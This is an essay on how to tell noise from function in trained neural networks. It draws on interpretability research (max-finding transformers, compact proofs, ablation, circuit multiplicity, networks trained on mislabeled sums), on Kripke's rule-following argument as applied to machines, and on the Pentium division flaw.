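A better argument is based on many networks together. Their lists differ from base to base and grow during training, but they all partly match the gcd function. Charton describes the networks as learning a sieve, which handles one new prime at a time and would eventually give every gcd. On this view, the base-10 network is an unfinished gcd calculator. The pattern is real and doesn't depend on anyone's interest in gcds. But the networks share it because Charton trained them all on gcds, so it is evidence about their training, not about what one network's weights compute on their own.

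Evidence from inside the network could also help. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that when a language model gives a wrong answer, probes can often recover the correct one from its internal activity. They did so for 94.4% of the model's errors in division, 56.8% in subtraction and 26.3% in multiplication. If the gcd network represented gcds of 5 and 15 differently but output 5 for both, that would be some reason to think its last steps lose information, although a probe finds only the quantity it was trained to find. Charton studied only inputs and outputs, but the results suggest that the network didn't distinguish some gcds even internally. When its answer for gcds of 1 changed to 73, its answers for gcds of 3, 7 and 9 changed with it.

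In the pizza network, the secondary frequencies strengthen the network's own top answer on inputs where the main term is weak. One part makes up for a shortcoming of another, which might justify speaking of a fault without relying on the correct sums. The gcd network's answers show no sign of a part that makes up for the missing factor of 3. Someone who used that network to simplify 45/60 would get 9/12 and could fairly call it faulty, but only because of what she wanted it to do.

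## Telling noise from function without the right answer

Some fact about a network might distinguish noise from function without reference to the right answer or to what anyone wants from the network. A residual might be noise if leaving it out shortens the description, if it has no structure, if it changes from one training run to the next, or if removing it doesn't disturb the rest.

### Networks that find the largest number

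In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that we can use to try out all four criteria. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

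Each network has a single attention head and no block of neurons. The head gives each number a score that depends almost entirely on its size and rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. It exponentiates the scores to get weights, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 40. Each number has its own row of 64 contributions, one for each possible answer, and the logits are roughly the weighted average of the rows for the four input numbers. In the row for 41, the largest contribution is to the answer 41, so the head in effect copies the largest number. The positions of the numbers and a skip connection around the head add small extra terms.

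Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers. Above a threshold that averages 6.6 across the networks, a row's largest contribution always goes to the matching answer. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, copying is unreliable for the numbers from 0 to 5, so the network may well give a wrong answer to an input such as 2, 4, 1, 3. Does this network compute the maximum, or "the maximum, except among small numbers"?

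The longer description fits better, but it still doesn't account for most of an average network's errors. Suppose that copying fails for the seven numbers from 0 to 6. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of those numbers, while a network of average accuracy gives about 13,400 wrong answers, so more than four fifths of its errors must be on other inputs. Many of these errors probably come from near-ties. On the input 41, 40, 40, 40, for example, the number 41 gets only 53% of the weight, and about one input in 16 contains both its largest number and the number one less.

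The average also hides differences between networks. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points implies that a few poor networks make a large share of the mistakes. In the best networks, small numbers could be the main source of error.

### Short descriptions

The idea that noise is whatever a short description leaves out has an exact version. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. One can also describe x in two parts, by first giving a program for a set S that contains x and then saying which member of S it is. The total length is

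K(S) + log₂|S|

where |S| is the number of members. If this is within c bits of K(x), the first part contains the structure and the second is noise. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) discusses this measure, called *sophistication*, which is the smallest K(S) that meets the condition. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explains it as the amount of "interesting code" in a nearly shortest program, as opposed to random data.

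Suppose a network answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and 100 of its answers are ten too low. If these errors are scattered at random, listing their locations takes about 800 bits, and no shorter description exists. Addition is then the structure, and the locations of the errors are noise. But if the errors occur exactly when both numbers end in 9, a program describing the network's answers needs only one extra clause instead of the 800 bits. The faulty rule is then the structure and the errors are not noise, although the network is 99% accurate in both cases.

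Researchers have begun to grade circuit descriptions in a similar way. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) combines a measure of faithfulness with one of complexity, based on the principle of minimum description length.

The main objection is that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. A full table of answers for one of Gross and colleagues' networks takes about 100 million bits, while "the maximum" with a list of 13,400 scattered exceptions takes about 240,000. But the network's 8,320 weights also determine every answer, and at 32 bits each they take about 266,000 bits, slightly more than the maximum with exceptions. If one could round the weights to 16 bits without changing any answers, they would take 133,000 bits and be by far the shortest description. Whether the network had made mistakes would then depend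 on the number format, which would be odd.

The training script with its random seed is an even shorter description. With the same software, a few pages of code would reproduce the weights and every mistake, so nothing would be left over as noise, but the code wouldn't show how the network finds the largest number. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more generally that many complex objects lose their complexity if programs can run for as long as they like. Its example is two fluids swirling as they mix, which a simulation could reproduce from simple starting conditions.

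A defender can reply that changing the language changes description lengths by at most the length of a translator, since a program in one general-purpose language also runs in another if a translator is added. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice of language matters only for short data. This is a good reply where the savings are large. Describing GPT-J's answers as a + b with exceptions saves about 54,000 bits over the full table, and no reasonable change of language would reverse that. But plus and quus differ by a single clause, which is shorter than most translators, so the choice of language could still determine which of them has the shorter description.

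Settling the disputed cases would therefore require a privileged language, and nobody has found one. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the search for a natural reference machine the most important open problem it lists, and probably the hardest. The 2011 treatise suggests reducing the problem by building existing scientific knowledge into the language. That would give addition a short description, but only because people already know about it.

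The tolerance c is also a problem because it affects what counts as noise. If a pattern in the errors would save 30 bits, it counts as structure when c is 20 but as noise when c is 40. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that, for most versions of sophistication, a small change in the tolerance can greatly change the result.

### Residuals without visible structure

One can check the residual alone for a pattern instead of comparing whole descriptions. Gross and colleagues did this for the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices of weights. They removed the one or two strongest patterns from each matrix and plotted the remaining entries. The entries followed a bell curve, and the matrices looked like noise.

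They then replaced these entries with random draws from the same distribution and multiplied the matrices again. They did this 100 times and measured the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product. It averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In the real network it was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the residual wasn't random. Its errors tend to be larger for larger numbers.

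Gross and colleagues suspect this is because errors do less harm there. If the largest number is 60, the next largest is on average about 15 lower, but if it is 8, the next largest is only about 2 lower. A small error in the scores is much more likely to matter in the second case.

A claim of "no structure" can therefore mean merely that nobody has found any. Here each matrix looked random on its own, but their product had a pattern. Relabeling similarly removed the jumble of frequencies in Nguyen's multiplication network. No general test could rule out further patterns, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

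Even a perfect test for structure wouldn't be enough to identify noise. The pattern in the attention errors is real, but it doesn't help the network find the largest number. The answers from a network that has memorized a telephone directory have no pattern, but they are exactly what that network computes.

### Differences between training runs

Another proposal is to train many networks in the same way and count as noise whatever differs between them. This would filter out quirks caused by the starting weights. If one adder in a hundred gave 28 for 19 + 19, its answer would look like a fluke.

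The key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network fail this test because they differ from run to run, yet the network can't add without the ones it learned. Faults can also recur, so it isn't enough to require only that the outputs or the general algorithm recur. In the networks that find the largest number, copying breaks down for the smallest numbers in run after run, and the number at which it becomes reliable varies little, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

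This is probably because all the networks learned from the same kind of data. Each saw 384,000 random examples, of which only about 55 would have consisted entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so errors on such inputs hardly affected the loss, whatever the starting weights.

A whole population of networks can share a mistake, just as Boghossian's whole community can take a cow for a horse. The criterion also makes what counts as one network's mistake depend on the other networks, even though deleting the other 150, or training 150 more on data with plenty of small numbers, would not change how that network works.

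### Parts that one can remove

Ablation can show how a residual is connected to the rest of a network, which differences between runs don't show. A residual is *causally separable* if removing it leaves everything else working. Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on the positions of the numbers, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is good evidence that the networks don't need that part to find the largest number, although some answers could in principle have become right while others became wrong, leaving the average almost unchanged.

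When a residual changes a network's answers, separability shows that the network has distinct parts, but not which part is noise. For example, a cash register might add up prices and take 10% off on Tuesdays, with a discount routine that a programmer can delete without disturbing the addition. The Tuesday totals are right if the shop wants to offer the discount, but wrong if the routine was left over from a previous owner, even though the machine could be identical inside in both cases.

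The result of removing part of a network also depends on what replaces it. When Zhang and colleagues tested the manual circuit in GPT-2 small, replacing the removed parts with values from other prompts instead of averages, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 15.2% to 40.6%, and the share of right answers fell from 99.5% to 91.2%. The errors are thus more separable from the circuit when the replacements are averages.

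Networks can also compensate for the removal of a part, which researchers call the hydra effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it among the limits on what interventions can achieve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a related problem. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either part alone doesn't change the output, so each looks like a harmless residual, but removing both makes the output always 0.

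Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. A finer test sets one part to 0 while X is 1 and leaves the rest of the network running. If A is set to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but a circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both parts matches the network in every such test. This test is an improvement and requires no right answers, but it would reveal a discount routine just as well as a mistake.

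### Proofs with a worst-case residual

Ablation usually replaces a residual with something harmless, such as an average. Gross and colleagues instead assumed that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt the network's accuracy most. If the explained parts still produce the right answer, the real network must produce it too. The result is a theorem of the form

average of f(l, M(t)) ≥ b

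where M(t) is the network's output for input t, l is the correct answer and f is the score, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

Running the network on every input gives an exact value for b but requires a very long computation. Understanding the network allows shorter proofs. The *cubic* proof relies on a fact about weighted averages, and its number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs in each position. For the input 12, 5, 50, 30, the proof checks inputs that contain 50, 30 and just one of the other two numbers. If the network gets all of those right, it must get the original right as well.

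The *sub-cubic* proofs also use the fact that attention rises steeply with the size of a number. A number well below the maximum gets so little weight that one can assume it has the most harmful row of any such number. If the top two numbers are too close together, the proof counts the answer as wrong. More compact versions approximate the attention scores and the skip connection by their simplest patterns and bound the remainder.

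| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest bounds on attention and skip connection | 2 million | 28.3% |

The operation counts for the last three are similar at this size, but they grow at different rates for larger networks. Nearly all of the gap between the 70.2% guarantee and 99.92% comes from what the proof doesn't cover, so the guarantee doesn't mean that the network is wrong 30% of the time.

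Short proofs matter most when a network has too many possible inputs to run them all. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. Checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

The most compact proofs give weak bounds because small unexplained errors compound. On the scale of the attention figures above, each step up in the size of a number adds about 7 to its score. The true residual differs by at most 1.85 within a row, or about a quarter of a step, but finding this requires multiplying the four matrices, which shorter proofs are meant to avoid. Without that multiplication, Gross and colleagues' best bound was 5.67. A method that takes less computation gave 97, or about 14 steps, and a cruder one gave 2,732, or about 390 steps, although the numbers only range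 from 0 to 63. All these bounds allow for the errors in the separate matrices combining in the worst way. They mostly don't, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why not.

The problem is worse in deep networks. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), researchers tried to build such proofs automatically for a small language model that writes children's stories, using a tool that breaks the model's activity into separate features. If each layer can stretch existing errors by a factor of K, then

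error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

If K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 after ten layers. The researchers obtained informative bounds within single layers, but not for the whole model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. They are the most exact treatment of unexplained error so far, and their standard is explicit, because the correct answer l appears in the theorem. Gross and colleagues say that f could be any measure of performance. One could also replace the maximum with "the maximum, except among small numbers" and look for a proof of that. If l were the network's own answer, running every input would give a score of 100%. The proofs show how much of a stated specification an explanation can guarantee, but they don't determine which specification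 to use.

### How precise should an interpretation be?

Gross and colleagues' most compact proofs fail because they have to account for every small error. One might reply that no interpretation should try to. Vaintrob (2025) writes in *Dmitry's Koan* that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." At a very coarse scale, counting which short sequences of words are common accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained language model and one with 80 billion parameters, but nobody would say those counts explain the large model. At the finest scale, one would have to explain every accident of training.

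Vaintrob lists four sources of imprecision:

- Noise in the data: photographs are blurred and labels are sometimes wrong.
- Sampling: the training examples are a limited selection from all possible ones.
- Training: the result depends on the starting weights and on the order of the examples.
- Approximation: a network often can't compute a function exactly, as when ReLU neurons, whose outputs consist of straight pieces, have to produce a smooth curve.

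The last source affects even networks that train on every possible input with correct labels. More training can't remove it entirely. Vaintrob accepts that an explanation may treat the difference between the ideal function and the network's version as imprecision.

Vaintrob then looks for a principled scale. Including everything that lowers the training loss would require an interpretation to cover every memorized example. Using the loss on unseen examples is better, but some memorized text, such as a quotation from obscure fan fiction, may appear in both sets of data. He therefore proposes blurring the network. Researchers choose a loss, L, somewhat higher than the trained network's, and randomly pick weights near the trained ones that give a loss of about L. Langevin sampling can do this by combining ordinary training steps with random nudges. The blurred network should lose whatever takes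 a lot of information to store but does little to lower the loss. Researchers can then repeat an experiment on the blurred network to see which findings still hold.

This gives "noise" a clear meaning relative to L. But the loss depends on the labels, so this definition still depends on the right answers. For the networks that find the largest number, the label is the true maximum.

The method does not necessarily favor the target function. An adder could handle carries of any length correctly, for example. A carry passes through a column only when the column's digits sum to nine, which happens in 10% of cases, so each additional column it must pass through makes the input about ten times rarer. Blurring would probably destroy the longest carries first and leave something like short-carry addition. At that scale, an interpretation may ignore the network's *correct* answers to sums with long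 carries as detail.

Measuring the blurred network's KL divergence from the original would avoid the labels. The scale would then depend only on the network and the choice of inputs. But rare right answers and rare wrong ones would fade in the same way, so the method would separate common from uncommon behavior rather than function from error. That may be all Vaintrob needs, since he wants to know how complete an interpretation is, not which answers are mistakes. He also doubts that loss is the best measure of precision, partly because some networks can lower their loss just by scaling up their largest logits.

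### Several explanations that pass the same tests

All four criteria, and the choice of a scale, apply to a residual. But equally good descriptions of the same network can differ in which parts they treat as residual.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking for each of the two mixed cases separately. The researchers removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

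The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful mappings in total. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer parts were idle.

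Some of this variety is trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that adding a variable with no effect on the output gives a new faithful description. But Méloux and colleagues also found real conflicts between explanations over which steps the network takes, and preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

More recent results suggest that the problem extends beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters contain circuits that do the same job with different parts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven reasonable choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that different settings of a search method can produce circuits of very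 different sizes with the same error.

All the explanations agree on the XOR network's outputs, so its target function is not in doubt. The value departures are uncertain, because a neuron that belongs to the mechanism in one perfect circuit is left over in another. Calling a neuron noise is therefore incomplete unless we also name the circuit.

Output departures may be affected too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and rarer otherwise. Wrong answers tend to have low confidence, so the mechanism is often least certain when we want to know whether an answer came from the function or from noise.

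Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if each serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling what the network does, and that researchers should state that purpose.

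## Design, training and use as sources of the standard

People know without examining a pocket calculator's circuits that it ought to add, because a company built it to add and they bought it for that reason. This standard is real, but it lies outside the mechanism. Trained networks also have a history and users, so perhaps these supply the standard that the weights don't.

### Kripke on machines

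Kripke applied his error argument to machines in a long footnote to his 1982 book and in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the argument from a transcript of one lecture. Kripke argues against functionalism, the view that mental states resemble the states of a program, which can run on many kinds of hardware. He questions the assumption that a physical computer runs one particular program.

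A program for multiplication covers all numbers, but a real machine has limited memory, makes occasional errors and eventually breaks down. Burgess defines a rival function, "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below N and 0 otherwise, where N exceeds the number of particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever receive an input on which the two functions differ. Kripke denies that malfunction is a physical property, which challenges the reply that a multiplying machine *would* give the product if it didn't malfunction. Something malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physicists stopped explaining things by their purposes four centuries ago.

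Burgess suggests that malfunction is a relation between a machine and a program, so that x malfunctions *considered as an implementation of program y*. Once someone has named the program, the machine's behavior determines whether it malfunctions. The five-digit adder fails at 555 + 446 as an implementation of addition, but works perfectly as an implementation of a shorter carrying rule. People rarely notice that they have to choose a program, because the machines around them come from designers who had one in mind. A computer that fell from the sky would have no designer, and so no intended program to choose.

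Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, defends the argument that we recognize a breakdown only because we already assume that the machine computes a certain function. If it computes a different function, the supposed breakdown may be part of its normal operation. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, gives the example of a gear that gets stuck. Relative to a strange enough program, a gear that didn't stick would be faulty.

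From the circuits of an alien calculator, an engineer could work out whether it will answer 125 or 5 to 68 + 57, but would still not know which answer the aliens wanted. The answer it will give is a fact about g, the function it realizes. Several of Feser's readers objected that an engineer could open the machine and look, but this is a good objection only to someone who thinks the machine's next answer is a mystery.

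Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual account of computing needs only a "very minor and natural elaboration" to avoid the circularity. Roughly, the elaboration adds normal operating conditions, so that a machine computes a function if its causal organization would make it give that function's values for as long as those conditions held. For a chip that multiplies, the conditions might include a supply of about five volts and a temperature below 85 degrees, and one can state both without mentioning multiplication.

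Buechner's argument suggests a reply. An overheated chip also obeys physical laws, and conditions that are normal for computing one function may count as a breakdown for another. Stabler seems right that the conditions needn't mention the function, but someone still has to justify calling them normal. For a chip, the justification is usually the maker's data sheet, so it still depends on the designer.

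This dispute matters less for a trained network, which operates normally when the computer multiplies and adds the weights as the software specifies. Under that condition, the five-digit adder always answers 0901 to 555 + 446. Stabler's proposal can therefore distinguish what a network computes from failures of its hardware, but it assigns the network g.

Burgess raises another reply, based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, that would put the standard outside both the machine and its designer. Perhaps some functions are more natural than others, regardless of human interests. A diamond splits along one of its natural planes even if the cutter's taps are imprecise, and multiplication might similarly be the function a machine computes even if its answers are imperfect. Burgess finds this incredible. The reply would also need a rule for how far a machine's answers may depart from a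 natural function. Addition may be more natural than any function that matches GPT-J's answers exactly, but those answers differ from addition on nearly a fifth of the questions.

### Faults, bugs and miscomputation

*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker 2018) defines miscomputing as computing in a way that violates a computational norm. A laptop with a dead battery isn't doing what it should, but it isn't miscomputing, because it isn't computing. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero's 2013 taxonomy of computing errors covers the design of a system as well as its operation. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker complains that Fresco, Primiero and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini sometimes treat every malfunction of a computer as a miscomputation.

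| What happens | Does the machine carry out its program? | Does it meet its specification? |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is dead | no | no |
| Radiation flips a stored digit, and 2 + 2 comes out as 6 | no | no |
| The programmer wrote "carry if the column exceeds 10", so 5 + 5 gives 0 | yes | no |
| The specification asks for whole dollars, but the customer needed cents | yes | yes |

The adder's answer of 0901 most resembles the programmer's mistake, because there is no physical fault and any other computer with the same weights would give the same answer. But no programmer wrote the carrying rule. Researchers wrote a training script and chose the examples, and the script also ran as written.

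Piccinini holds that a physical system computes only if it has a *teleological function*, something that it is for. Designers can give it one by what they intend, and users by what they do with it. But Tucker explains that something can have the function of computing F only if it, or at least a properly working member of its kind, can compute F. For example, wanting a rock to run a video game does not give it that function.

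This condition is hard to apply to the five-digit adder, which can't add numbers with long carries. Other networks can, including many of the 46 that Quirke and colleagues trained later, but it is unclear whether the adder belongs to the same kind as those deeper networks. If it does, it may have the function of adding and perform it badly. If its kind includes only networks with exactly its weights, no member of the kind can add, and adding can't be its function.

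Tucker separates what a system computes from what it should compute, two questions that Piccinini's view ties together. On Tucker's view, what a system computes depends only on how it is organized and how it would respond to each input, and that organization doesn't settle what it should compute. The adder therefore computes g, rather than addition with occasional errors, and the most one can say is that it ought to compute f. One can then call 0901 a mistake without treating it as noise in a computation of f, but one still has to say where the "ought" comes from.

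Tucker admits that the view may be too generous, since it may imply that the solar system computes something. The view also leaves some labels open. Suppose a component gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It is an AND gate if high voltage stands for 1, and an OR gate if high voltage stands for 0. Tucker, drawing on work by Joe Dewhurst, accepts that nothing in the component determines which label applies. Geiger and colleagues' account of implementation doesn't require a designer either. In one of their examples, a small network exactly implements a logic circuit even though the network's output can be any non-negative number and the circuit's can only be 0 or 1. The translation depends only on whether the network's output is above zero. This explains how a value departure can be harmless, but it doesn't explain how an output can be wrong.

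### The Pentium division flaw

*Computational Implementation* (2016) observes that computer scientists use computational models mainly as blueprints. If a blueprint shows a window that the house lacks, the builder has made a mistake, but if a surveyor's drawing of the finished house shows that window, the drawing is wrong. Chip designers start with a blueprint, whereas researchers describe a neural network's circuits after training, so their descriptions are like the surveyor's drawing.

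In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. The best-known example is

4195835 / 3145727 = 1.333820449… (correct)
4195835 / 3145727 = 1.333739068… (Pentium)

Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3145727 gives a number that is 256 too low.

The chip worked out quotients one base-4 digit at a time. At each step it looked up the next digit, q, in a table, using the leading digits of the divisor d and of the current remainder r. It then calculated a new remainder:

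new r = 4r − qd

The digit q could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits allow the chip to correct a digit that was slightly too high. But there is a limit to how much later digits can correct. Each is at most 2 and is worth a quarter of the one before, so together they can add at most

2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

of a unit in the current place. The remainder therefore has to stay within two thirds of the divisor.

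Some entries at the edge of the table should have been 2 but were missing, and the chip read them as 0. For these entries, 4r could be as large as 8/3 of the divisor d. Subtracting 2d would have reduced this to 2d/3, but subtracting nothing left a remainder too large for later digits to correct. Intel reported five missing entries. Ken Shirriff, an engineer who photographed the circuit in 2024, counted 16, of which only five can affect an answer. Like value departures, the other eleven differ from the intended table without changing any quotient.

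Nothing was physically wrong with the chips. Every Pentium with this table gave the same answer, as its circuit required. The chip therefore correctly implemented the circuit that Intel manufactured, but it failed to implement division. Hardly anyone doubts that the Pentium's answer was an error, even though Intel estimated that only one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, which put the chip much closer to its target function than any of the arithmetic networks with known mistakes.

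The Pentium's specification existed before the chip did. Intel had sold the Pentium as a processor that divides, and engineers could state what that required without looking at the chip's answers. According to *Computational Intention*, people in practice seldom prove that a program meets its specification, so they run it and see whether it behaves as predicted. If it doesn't, the program is at fault, whereas a failed prediction from a circuit description of a network counts against the description.

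The specification is therefore the chip's own standard, not merely one that critics happened to apply. It has that status because of how the chip came to exist, just as a banknote is genuine because of who printed it. A perfect copy of the chip that formed by accident would give the same quotients, but none of them would be errors.

Kripke's skeptic could still ask what made it true that the engineers meant division rather than "division, except for these five entries". Feser similarly argues that if we have to ask a programmer what a machine is supposed to compute, the answer isn't in the machine. The Pentium's standard therefore depends on there being facts about what people mean. This dependence is a serious problem for explaining the human mind as a computer, because the explanation would be circular. It is a smaller problem for an account of networks, which can take human intentions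 for granted.

### Function without a designer

The five-digit adder was also meant to add, since Quirke and Barez chose addition as the task and supplied the correct sums. But they didn't design its heads and neurons the way Intel's engineers designed the division table, so their intention doesn't determine what any part is for. Philosophers of biology have faced a similar question about organs, which have no designer.

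Their best-known answer appeals to selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and passed them on. Ruth Millikan concludes that the heart's function is to pump. A diseased heart has the same history, so it still has this function and can fail to perform it. Fred Dretske extends the idea to learning. If a state in an animal's brain indicates danger, and learning connects it to running away *because* it indicates danger, the state acquires the function of indicating danger and can misrepresent. Nicholas Shea's more recent account covers outcomes that a system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilized.

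Burgess rejects the biological version, arguing that a Darwinian can say that hearts pump blood but not that they are *for* pumping it, since nobody intended them to. An artificial heart is for pumping because its inventor designed it to. Millikan can reply that "for" has a historical sense that requires no intention, so the disagreement is partly verbal. But Burgess still has a point, because the fact that pumping helped hearts to spread doesn't obviously mean that they *ought* to pump.

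Training fits the selection account quite well. In a simple version with weight decay, each step changes a weight w as follows:

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If a weight doesn't affect the loss, its derivative is zero and it shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. A weight can settle at a nonzero value only where ∂L/∂w = −λw, which means that shrinking it further would raise the loss. In this sense, training keeps weights because of what they do. Without weight decay, a useless weight could stay at its initial value.

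According to Feser, Buechner objects to a similar proposal about the brain on the grounds that, for any program natural selection might have put there, some other program would have had the same survival value. Millikan replies to objections of this kind with the example of male hoverflies, which chase females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. One could invent a rule that differs from this one only for movements no hoverfly has ever seen. But past hoverflies mated because their turns fitted the ordinary rule, and the invented exception explains none of their success. The same reasoning favors plus over quus as an account of what training selected, as long as the exception played no part in training.

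Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, points out that Millikan's answer to Kripke may work for words connected with our evolutionary past, such as "milk", but that it is unclear how it would work for "wicket keeper". A network that does arithmetic avoids this difficulty, because all of its training concerned arithmetic.

It has another problem, which philosophers usually discuss with the example of a frog. Frogs snap at flies, and also at other small dark things that move. The function of the frog's detector could be to find flies or to find small dark moving things. In the frog's natural surroundings these were mostly the same, so detecting either helped it to eat.

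The adder's carrying heads raise the same question. With random digits, a carry from one column has to pass through two successive columns that sum to nine only about 0.45% of the time (0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1). Almost all the reduction in loss came from shorter carries. Training may have kept the heads because they get carries right, in which case they fail at 555 + 446. Or it may have kept them because they register short carries, in which case they work correctly on that sum too, and no part of the network has the function of handling long carries. Both effects reduced the loss on the same examples. So the selection account explains how a network could make mistakes, but it doesn't establish whether the answer 0901 is one.

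### Networks trained on false sums

For the adder, the researchers' intention, the training labels and ordinary arithmetic all give 1001 as the answer to 555 + 446, but these sources can differ. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 97 and deliberately mislabeled some of the examples.

There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. In the main experiments, half of them were used for training. Of these training questions, 35%, or about 1,650, had labels drawn at random from the 97 possible answers. About one in 97 of these random labels was right by chance, so about 1,630 were false. The loss treated true and false labels alike. If the label for 3 + 5 was 61, for example, training rewarded the network for answering 61.

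The networks had a single layer of 500 neurons, which square their inputs. The outcome depended on the strength of the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Agreement with the true sums on unseen questions | Agreement with the labels on training questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5 | near 100% | 70% to 90% |
| 15 | near 100% | about 65% |
| 20 | about chance | about chance |

Without weight decay, the network learned to add and also memorized the false sums. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the true sums even for the mislabeled questions. At 20, it first learned to add, but then its weights shrank so far that it could neither add nor recall the false sums. Doshi and colleagues call the result at 15 "full inversion", because the network seems to do better on questions it has never seen than on those it trained on. But answers in the two columns are scored against different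 standards. That network adds correctly throughout, and its training score is low only because 35% of the training labels were random.

To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues measured how wave-like each neuron's weights were. They split the weights into frequencies and calculated

IPR = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where each s is the share of the total strength at one frequency. This quantity, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if all the strength is at one frequency and 1/97 if it is spread evenly. For each neuron they averaged the ratios for its three sets of weights, two for the inputs and one for the outputs. In the network without weight decay, the neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

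Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the neurons that had the lowest ratios, the network gradually stopped giving the false answers it had memorized, while its accuracy on the correctly labeled and unseen questions stayed high. Its agreement with the full set of training labels leveled off at about 65%. When they started with the neurons that had the highest ratios, the network lost the ability to add but still gave the memorized false answers. So the wave-like neurons do the addition, and the others store the false labels.

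The ratio doesn't depend on labels, so someone could find the two groups without knowing which sums are true. But the pruning results are symmetrical. As with the cash register's discount routine, they show that the parts can be separated, not which part performs the network's real function.

Suppose again that the label for 3 + 5 was 61. Network A, trained without weight decay, outputs 61, while Network B, trained with a weight decay of 15, outputs 8.

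| Standard | Network A: 61 | Network B: 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The training label | right | wrong |
| True addition | wrong | right |
| A user who wants the labels back | right | wrong |
| A user who wants sums | wrong | right |

On the selection account, the memorizing neurons in network A perform their function when they produce 61 for 3 + 5, because training kept them for producing such answers. The wave-like neurons perform theirs when they favor 8, even though this raises the loss, because training kept them for producing true sums on the roughly 3,000 correctly labeled questions. The two functions conflict on this question. If the network as a whole has the function of matching its labels, that function is addition with about 1,630 exceptions, and 61 is correct. Millikan's reply to quus doesn't help here, because these exceptions, unlike those in quus, did play a part in training.

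For network B, whether 8 is a mistake depends on what counts as selection. If only the loss counts, the network fails to do what training rewarded on about 1,630 questions. But weight decay was also part of training, and it removed most of the memorizing neurons, probably because storing separate answers takes more weight than a rule that covers thousands of questions. The remaining parts survived because they add, so on this view adding is their function and 8 is not a mistake. This second reading seems closer to Millikan's idea, since she asks why the surviving parts survived. But it oddly implies that a change in weight decay can turn 61 from a correct answer into an error.

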